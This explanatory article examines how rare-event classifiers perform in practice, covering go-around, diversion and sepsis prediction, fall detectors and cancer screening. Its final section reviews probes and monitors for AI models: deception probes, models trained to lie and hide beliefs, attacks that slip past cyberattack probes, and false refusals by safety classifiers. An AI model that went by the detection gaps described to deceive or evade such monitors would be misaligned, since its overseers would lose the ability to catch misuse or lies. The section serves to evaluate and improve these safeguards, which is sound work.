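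Some of the Philadelphia model's inputs would not be available in live use, including the number of arrivals and departures in the 5, 10 and 15 minutes after the aircraft reaches the prediction point. A go-around disrupts the traffic that follows it, so these counts may reveal the outcome. The paper does not report results without them, so their effect on recall and precision is unknown.

### New York

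Ding and colleagues trained a neural network on 585,680 flights, including 2,302 go-arounds. It updates its prediction every half mile from 10 NM to the runway. The results are far better than those for the other airports with a natural class ratio:

| Distance from runway | Go-arounds still to come | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 NM | 231 | 92% | 59% |
| 4 NM | 173 | 92% | 54% |
| 2 NM | 101 | 92% | 41% |
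| 1 NM | 67 | 93% | 34% |

According to the paper's text, the model can predict about one in three to five go-arounds, which contradicts the figures in the table. The reported accuracy of 99.71% supports the table, because it matches 212 of 231 go-arounds caught and 150 false alarms in about 58,600 flights. If the model had caught only a quarter of the go-arounds at the same precision, accuracy would have been about 99.6%.

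Precision falls as the aircraft gets closer, although one would expect prediction to become easier. This is mostly because the event rate also falls. The researchers removed each go-around from the test once it had begun, so the number still to come fell from 231 to 67, while false alarms fell only from 150 to about 122.

The Munich model's recall fell from 54% at 2 NM to 6% at 8 NM, presumably because many causes of a go-around have not yet arisen when the aircraft is several minutes away. The New York model's recall was as high at 10 NM as at 1 NM, which is harder to explain. An earlier model for the same airport, by some of the same researchers, caught 42% of go-arounds at 2 NM with a precision of 15.5%, according to Dhief and colleagues.

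The team used the test set to choose the threshold for each distance and apparently also to choose the best of 1,296 versions of the network. With 231 positives, choosing the threshold this way should change recall only slightly, and choosing the network this way might add several percentage points, but neither could raise recall from 42% to 92%.

Better data may explain part of the improvement. The New York model used records of movements on the runway, which the Munich model lacked, and its most important inputs included how long the aircraft ahead had spent on the runway and how many objects were on it. These inputs should help in the last few miles, but much less at 10 NM.

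The team also shuffled the flights before splitting them, so flights that landed minutes apart could end up in different sets. The runway may be another source of leakage. Ding and colleagues note that historical data include the runway on which a flight actually landed, which a live system has to guess. In one of their examples, a flight approached runway 22L, went around and landed on 22R. If the model's inputs used the final runway for such flights, the flights would appear misaligned with it from the start, though this is speculation. The best way to check the results would be a test on flights from a later year, using only data available in real time.

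#### F2 and the opposite view of false alarms

Ding and colleagues chose their thresholds by F2, which favours recall, because they considered a missed go-around much more harmful than a false alarm. The SafeOPS team took the opposite view for a similar tool.

Which choice is better depends on how people respond to the warning. If it only prompts a pilot or controller to watch more closely, a precision of 54% may be acceptable. But if controllers react to a warning at 4 NM as they did in the trials, nearly half of the resulting go-arounds would be unnecessary. F2 sets a fixed balance between missed events and false alarms, regardless of how people will use the warning.

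### Barcelona

Zuazo Angulo compared several neural networks and ways of labelling the data on a balanced test set of 264 go-arounds and 264 landings. In ordinary traffic, only about 0.2% of approaches end in a go-around. Zuazo Angulo notes that precision is needed to tell how many alarms would be correct, and readers can easily calculate precision at the 0.2% rate from the thesis's detailed results.

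| Time before go-around or landing | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision, balanced test | Precision at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 30 s | 86% | 40% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 3 min | 86% | 31% | 72% | 0.6% |
| 1 min 30 s | 89% | 23% | 79% | 0.8% |
| 30 s | 91% | 16% | 85% | 1.1% |

On the balanced set, nearly four out of five alarms raised 90 seconds in advance were correct. In 1,000 ordinary approaches, the same model would raise about 231 alarms, about two of them correct. A higher threshold would produce fewer alarms, but the balanced set is too small to show how well that would work. The lowest nonzero false-alarm rate it can measure is one in 264 landings, or about 0.4%, and at that rate even perfect recall would give a precision of only about 35%.

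The test was well suited to its main purpose, comparing network designs, because every network was evaluated on the same cases. The transformer was the most accurate. The thesis also tested the Barcelona model on Madrid's traffic, where it classified nearly every approach as a go-around. Removing two inputs that depended on runway length made the predictions more useful, though still worse than at Barcelona. A model's false-alarm rate at one airport may therefore be a poor guide to its rate at another.

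### Hard landings

Predicting hard landings avoids one problem with predicting go-arounds, because the label records a physical event instead of the pilot's decision. The E-Pilots system warns a flight crew of a likely hard landing while they can still go around. Using data from 58,177 commercial flights, its developers reported an average recall of 85% and a specificity of 74%, which means a false-alarm rate of 26%.

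The precision depends on how hard a landing must be to count as hard. About 3% of the alarms would be correct if one landing in 100 is hard, and about 0.3% if one in 1,000 is. In either case, the system would raise an alarm on about a quarter of all approaches. A crew that obeyed every alarm would go around roughly 80 times as often as crews do now, and each extra go-around has its own risks and uses fuel.

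With a recall of 85% and a specificity of 74%, the system can still tell hard landings from others much better than chance. At a higher threshold, it might help crews with the few approaches that look worst. To judge that, one would need to know its recall at a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

### Diversions

A diversion, in which an aircraft lands at an airport other than its destination, is about as rare as a go-around. Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026), in *Generative augmentation of imbalanced flight records for flight diversion prediction*, review earlier attempts to predict diversions, including one by Di Ciccio and colleagues that had a recall of 74% and a precision of 91%. In that study's data, 68 of 1,130 flights (6%) were diversions. If only 0.2% of flights were diversions, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 24%.

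Dalmau and Gawinowski had far more data, 13.6 million flights in the European flight-planning zone, of which 0.2% diverted. Their model had 32% recall and 82% precision. Hidden stratification appeared again when they later examined a live trial, where recall was 70% for diversions caused by extremely poor visibility and zero for those related to storms.

Aly and colleagues had only 127 diversions in about 61,000 US flights. To compensate, they trained four generators, programs that learn the patterns in real records and produce new ones, and added 1,000 synthetic diversions to the classifier's training data. They tested only on real flights. PR-AUC was 0.066 with real training data alone and 0.44 with synthetic diversions from the best generator. The next two generators gave 0.34 and 0.28.

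These gains are probably too high, because the generators learned from all 127 diversions, including those in the test set. The synthetic records could therefore carry information about the test cases into the classifier's training data, as happens when developers apply SMOTE before the split. For example, both the generators and the classifier used each aircraft's registration number. The synthetic diversions presumably contain only the numbers of aircraft that diverted that month, so the classifier could learn to predict diversions for those aircraft.

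For each of the three more complex generators, the researchers also tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best combined score. PR-AUC on the real test flights made up a quarter of that score, so part of the reported gain may come from choosing settings that happened to suit those flights.

The researchers checked for copying and found no synthetic record that was nearly identical to a real one. This rules out the crudest form of leakage, but a synthetic record can reveal information about a test case without copying it. Among the three tuned generators, PR-AUC was highest for the one whose records were closest on average to real diversions, and lowest for the one whose records were furthest away. Either leakage or more realistic data could explain this pattern. The fourth generator, a simpler statistical model, was also fitted to all 127 diversions, including the test cases, but generally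 gave a lower PR-AUC than real data alone, so access to the test cases does not guarantee a better score.

To measure the actual benefit, researchers would have to set aside the test diversions before training the generators and choose the settings using other data. They could also use more real diversions. Aly and colleagues took one month of flights involving New York airports from a public database of US domestic flights. At the same rate, a full year would contain about 1,500 real diversions.

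## Evidence from classifiers in service

Most of the aviation models ran only on recorded flights. Hospitals have used one rare-event classifier in patient care since 2018, and several have published how it performed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

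In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which (6.6%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%), 843 of whom had sepsis, so its recall was 33% and its precision 12%.

Staff who responded only to each patient's first alarm would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded to every alarm, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

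An alarm raised the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it to 5.4%. Doctors had given all but 183 of the 843 patients timely antibiotics without needing the alarm, so the model gave a potentially useful warning for about one in every 38 patients it flagged.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two AUCs differed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

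Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have raised recall above 33% or changed the AUC of 0.63.

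#### Scores that came too late

A second Michigan test, on 77,000 patients, measured how much the model relied on doctors' own suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

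Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model given those orders as inputs can appear to predict sepsis. This is a form of leakage even though the model also receives the orders in service, because they arrive too late for the prediction to help anyone.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same lack of warning in two county emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits, the model had a recall of 14.7%, a precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

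#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the new version at four health systems and compares their results at the threshold that gave 60% recall in each. Two other studies ran the new version without showing clinicians the scores: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) at Mass General Brigham, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) at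 Tufts.

| Hospitals | Version | Encounters | Event rate | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 38,455 | 6.6% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Michigan, 2024–25 | Revised | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon | Revised | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | Revised | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | Revised | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
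| Mass General Brigham | Revised | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | Revised, not retrained | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model is clearly better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients at the four health systems. The revised model also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

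Precision is still low because sepsis is uncommon. The revised model at Mass General Brigham flagged 21% of patients and caught 82% of cases, while the original at Michigan flagged 18% and caught 33%. The two had nearly the same precision because the event rate at Mass General Brigham was less than half Michigan's. At Michigan's earlier event rate of 6.6%, the revised model's recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 23%. Similarly, MetroHealth had a lower false-alarm rate than Oregon (4% compared with 12%), but its precision was also lower.

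Some of the high AUCs also reflect easy negatives. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home the same day or soon after, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The model had to flag 36% of the patients in that group to catch 69% of the cases.

The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The definition with the highest AUC did not have the highest PR-AUC, partly because it counted less than half as many cases as the definition used to train the model.

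The recall of 60% at the four health systems excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, Michigan's recall falls from 60% to about 42%.

#### Scoring patients or scoring alarms

The table counts each hospital stay as one case, although the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also scored the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis began within eight hours of each prediction. AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alarms for each correct one.

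They argue that scoring by patient overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, their per-patient analysis used only the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually left within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

Other teams found a smaller drop. AUC was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours, and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems for sepsis within 12 hours. The Tufts team calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the score. They also used a version of the model without local retraining. Either choice could explain part of the difference.

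The number of alarms is a problem by any of these methods. At the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Many hospitals mute a patient's alarms for a time after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one.

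Better predictions may not lead to fewer deaths. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked Epic's model to better survival, a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes. Hospitals that start looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment is no better.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, from a 2026 meta-analysis. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection given the results above.

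### Fall detectors built on staged falls

A wearable fall detector calls for help when an older person falls and cannot get up. Real falls are hard to record, so developers have usually asked healthy volunteers to fall onto mats. Some of the resulting detectors had 100% recall and specificity in tests with these staged falls.

*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls, most of them by patients with a rare brain disease that affects balance. On average, recall was 57% and specificity was 83%. Over a day of monitoring three of the patients, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

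Falls staged by volunteers are another case of unrepresentative positives. The volunteers know they are about to fall, and a mat softens the impact, so the sensor readings differ from those of a real fall.

Even the results on real falls may overstate how well the classifiers work, because the researchers set some of the thresholds using the same 29 falls. The best recall they reported was 83% (24 of 29), which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 94%.

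The specificity of 83% depends on how the researchers counted negatives. They divided a week of recordings into 10,050 one-minute windows, then dropped every window with too little movement to trigger any of the algorithms, which left 1,170. An algorithm with average specificity raised about 199 false alarms in those windows. If they had counted all 10,050, its specificity would have been 98%, but the wearer would still have had about 28 false alarms a day.

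Later detectors did better. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector whose developers staged falls to resemble the most common real ones. It detected eight of ten real falls and raised 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four a day for someone who wears it all day and night.

Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, or 1,000 days per fall. Even the lower false-alarm rate would then mean about 1,200 false alarms for every fall. People at high risk fall more often, so they would have fewer false alarms per fall.

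In *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) reviewed 22 articles and noted that detectors developed on simulated falls perform poorly on real ones. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) trained and tested their detectors only on real falls. They had 143, the largest collection at the time. A recall of 80% measured on 143 falls would have a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 86%, if the falls were independent.

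### RARE25: early cancer at a realistic rate

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular camera examinations, but few of the images show early cancer or precancerous growth (neoplasia). The RARE25 challenge tested how well classifiers could find neoplasia when it appeared at a realistic rate. The challenge used stored images instead of live examinations, so it did not test the classifiers in service.

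*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which teams received 2,937 normal images and 158 with neoplasia from two Dutch hospitals. The organisers kept back a test set of 23,176 normal and 3,232 neoplastic images from 12 hospitals.

Neoplasia made up 12% of that test set, far more than in practice. The organisers therefore drew 1,000 samples, each with all the normal images and about 232 randomly selected neoplastic ones, so that normal images outnumbered neoplastic ones by 100 to 1. This showed how much the results depended on which neoplastic images were selected. However, the organisers sampled images rather than patients, so the samples may understate the uncertainty.

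Eleven teams submitted a final entry. The main metric was precision at the threshold that catches 90% of neoplastic images. The winning entry, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models and had an AUC of 0.92. Its precision was 32% on the full test set and 3.5% at a ratio of 100 non-neoplastic images to 1 neoplastic image. No other team did better, so at that ratio at least 27 of every 28 alarms from any entry would have been false.

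The change in class balance accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. The best entry caught nine in ten neoplastic images, and its precision of 32% on the full set implies that it also flagged about 27% of the normal ones. With 100 normal images to each neoplastic one, that false-alarm rate would give a precision of 3.3%.

#### Rankings by different metrics

The class ratio changed which team was best by PR-AUC. The German team had the highest PR-AUC on the full test set, 0.82. At a class ratio of 100 to 1, a team from the University of Tokyo came first in 58% of the samples and a Korean team in 40%, while the German team came first in almost none. Brabec and colleagues had shown in theory that a change in event rate could reverse a ranking.

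The German team led on precision at 90% recall under both ratios. At a fixed recall, the classifier with the lowest false-alarm rate has the highest precision at every event rate, so changing the class ratio cannot reverse the order. But with different selections of neoplastic images, another team came first in 40% of the samples.

#### Results before and after the final test

Several teams had expected much better results. One measured 25% precision at 90% recall by cross-validation on the training images, 5% of which were neoplastic. The shift to 100 negatives per positive would by itself have cut that precision to about 6%, but every team's final precision was below 4%. The rest of the drop probably came from differences between hospitals and from having so few positives to tune on.

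The Tokyo team's AUC fell from 0.95 in cross-validation to 0.77 on a separate set that the organisers used during development. The classifier's precision on that set was 1.1%, barely above the 1% it would get by flagging every image. Another team noticed a similar gap and warned that some of the public images it had used for early training might also be in the challenge data, which would be leakage.

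Every entry detected the advanced cancers in the organisers' examples, but most missed the subtlest ones. Regular examinations are meant to find cancer early, so a recall of 90% over all neoplastic images may overstate how useful these classifiers would be.

### Why misses are hard to count

Precision is fairly easy to measure in service because staff follow up the alarms and find out which were correct. Recall also requires a count of the events that the classifier missed, and staff seldom check cases that raised no alarm. Statisticians call these unchecked cases unverified negatives.

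Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases, of which 100 are events. The classifier flags 500 cases, including 60 of the events. Staff check all 500 and find the 60. They learn of ten of the other 40 events in some other way, but never learn of the remaining 30. Recall calculated from the service's records would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true recall is 60%. Checking a random 500 of the unflagged cases would find only about two of the 40 missed events.

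The sepsis studies have this problem even though they include every patient. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as a negative. If the model also missed the case, the miss counts as a correct negative, and if it raised an alarm that everyone ignored, the alarm counts as false.

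Alarms can also cause more patients to be counted as positive. A doctor who sees an alarm may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, much as a false go-around warning can look correct when controllers respond to it. They doubt the effect was large, because sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one. Silent tests, such as those at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, avoid this second problem but not the first.

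### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast-cancer screening has unverified negatives too, since a woman with a clear scan does not have a biopsy. But many of the cancers that radiologists miss grow and cause symptoms before the next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers, and counting them gives an estimate of how many cancers were missed.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used this method in a randomised trial of 105,915 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The researchers counted cancers diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

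The counts of cancers below follow from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than the standard group at the same false-alarm rate, and had 44% less reading to do. About 30% of the women they called back had cancer, compared with 25% in the standard group. The 30% figure is far higher than the precision of the best RARE25 entry, at a similar event rate. However, the trial measured radiologists working with AI, while RARE25 measured classifiers alone.

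Recall was also higher with AI (71.1%) than without it (60.0%) among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are the hardest to read, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to check that using only one reader for many scans would not increase missed cancers by more than an agreed margin, and it confirmed this.

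The recall figures are uncertain because they count only the cancers that were eventually found. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Some women in the standard group probably still had undetected cancers at the end of the follow-up, which would put that group's true recall below 73.8%. The cancers found in the AI group may also include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those does not benefit the patient.

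Comparing interval cancers avoids most of this difficulty, because both groups had the same follow-up and a harmless tumour rarely causes symptoms. But interval cancers are rare, and the trial had only about 175. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction, a trial would need about 1,900, which would require roughly 1.2 million women.

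## Classifiers that monitor AI models

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, also use classifiers to screen large amounts of data for rare events. They run these classifiers on what users type, on the model's replies, or on its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Some classifiers are meant to detect dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and others to detect signs that the model is being deceptive.

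A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced the activations, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost of a service.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks designed to study it. Because F1 depends on the event rate, they reject it and report recall with the false-alarm rate held below 10%, a limit that is far too loose for a busy service.

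### A million conversations a day

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. The table shows the classifier's precision if it catches all ten or only five, and the staff time needed at five minutes per alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision, all ten caught | Precision, five caught | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 8,300 |
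| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 830 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 84 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 5% | 9 |

If 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, even a classifier with perfect recall needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. Axelsson set the same requirement for intrusion detectors. AI developers can test whether a classifier meets it because they have plenty of harmless conversations, but measuring recall is much harder. By the rule of three, about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

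### Probes for deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise deceptive answers, using pairs of prompts that led a model to answer honestly or dishonestly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) quotes their AUC for distinguishing deceptive answers from ordinary ones as above 0.998. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive answers in one dataset.

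Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the test and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe's recall on deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2% (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*). The mistake affected only the threshold, so AUC could not have revealed it.

Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the belief they denied. Detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie (0.50 is chance). A language model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained models, at 0.82, partly because the researchers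 had only used models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

Even the labels in this field are uncertain, because a model that has come to believe a false statement is not lying when it repeats it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said. Some of the classifiers' apparent misses in earlier tests may therefore have been correct negatives.

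### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which the model's output could do significant harm, including requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The mean AUC was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

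The test sets were half high-stakes, which does not affect AUC or recall. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as borderline or uncertain, which probably made the test easier. The smallest set had 86 conversations, 43 of them low-stakes, so a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows no false alarms on that set.

McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. But high-stakes conversations are probably much more common than misuse. The probe's precision would be about 69% if they made up 5% of traffic, but 0.04% if they made up only ten in every million conversations.

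Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably. Half were positives, meaning high-stakes conversations. If only ten conversations in a million were positive, developers would have to read about 1.6 million random ones to find 16. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that training on a few positives and many negatives generally worked better than training on equal numbers, so developers should not discard negatives to match such scarce positives.

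### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. According to the published counts, 62% of the 3,175 training examples were attacks. Nearly all the examples were short, but users sometimes paste in whole codebases.

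The researchers tested each kind of input separately. The table compares their selected probe, which was trained only on short inputs, with two versions of an attention probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. An attention probe gives some parts of the text more weight than others.

| Kind of input | Attention probe, short training inputs | Attention probe, long inputs added | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
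|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 10% | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| **Misses** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks | 88% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns | 36% | 29% | 26% | 14% |
| Disguised attacks | 43% | 35% | 42% | 21% |

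The first attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It averages over the whole input, so a dangerous sentence has little effect on the score of a very long text. The selected probe uses the highest average from any ten consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). This keeps the rest of a long text from diluting the score, but it gives a long harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm. One design that used single highest scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long requests.

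A test with only short inputs would have shown none of this. The researchers also avoided a leak between training and test data by leaving out 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks, because these reused requests from the short training attacks.

They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as a point of missed attacks. At ten attacks per million requests, this treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight. One point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, while the ten points of missed attacks that count equally are a single attack.

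An earlier version weighted misses one-fifth as heavily. The probe selected with those weights raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. At a million requests a day, that would mean about 5,000 fewer false alarms and roughly one more missed attack. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because the earlier ones led to too many misses.

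### Thresholds after a model update

A probe depends on the model whose activations it reads, and developers replace their models often. Shire and Kim set thresholds to give a 1% false-alarm rate on public language models, then measured the rate again after an update to each model. The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and at least halved in one.

In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million conversations a day, that would have raised the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the comparisons where the rate moved this much. An update can shift the scores of harmless and harmful requests together, which keeps their order almost the same but pushes many harmless requests over the threshold.

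In a comparison across the models' layers, a check based on AUC detected only 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92%. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target and required no new dangerous examples.

### False refusals on real traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block dangerous requests and replies, mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on conversations that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms on public test data below fixed limits.

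Anthropic then tested the system on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes as not statistically significant. The increase could still matter, since at a million conversations a day it would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day.

The average also doesn't show differences between subjects. Sharma and colleagues note that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a research chemist might meet more refusals than a typical user. The false-alarm rate also depends on the classifier's rules. A version built by the same method with different rules had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

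Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. It would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month of traffic gives much better evidence of the refusal rate than a sample of 5,000 queries, in which a rate of 0.05% would produce two or three refusals.

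The 0.05% is the share of all queries that were flagged, dangerous or not. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same if dangerous queries are very rare. If ten queries per million were dangerous, the system would flag 500 per million, and at most 10 of those flags (2%) would be correct.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87% compared with the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the two figures come from different samples and from classifiers with different rules and thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design on production traffic. Compared with that rate, the reduction is about a third.

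### Dangerous examples made for the test

Nearly all of these tests use dangerous examples that people wrote for the test or generated with a language model. Real misuse may look different. The monitor may also learn to recognise how the examples were made, just as a fall detector trained on staged falls might learn to recognise the staging. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

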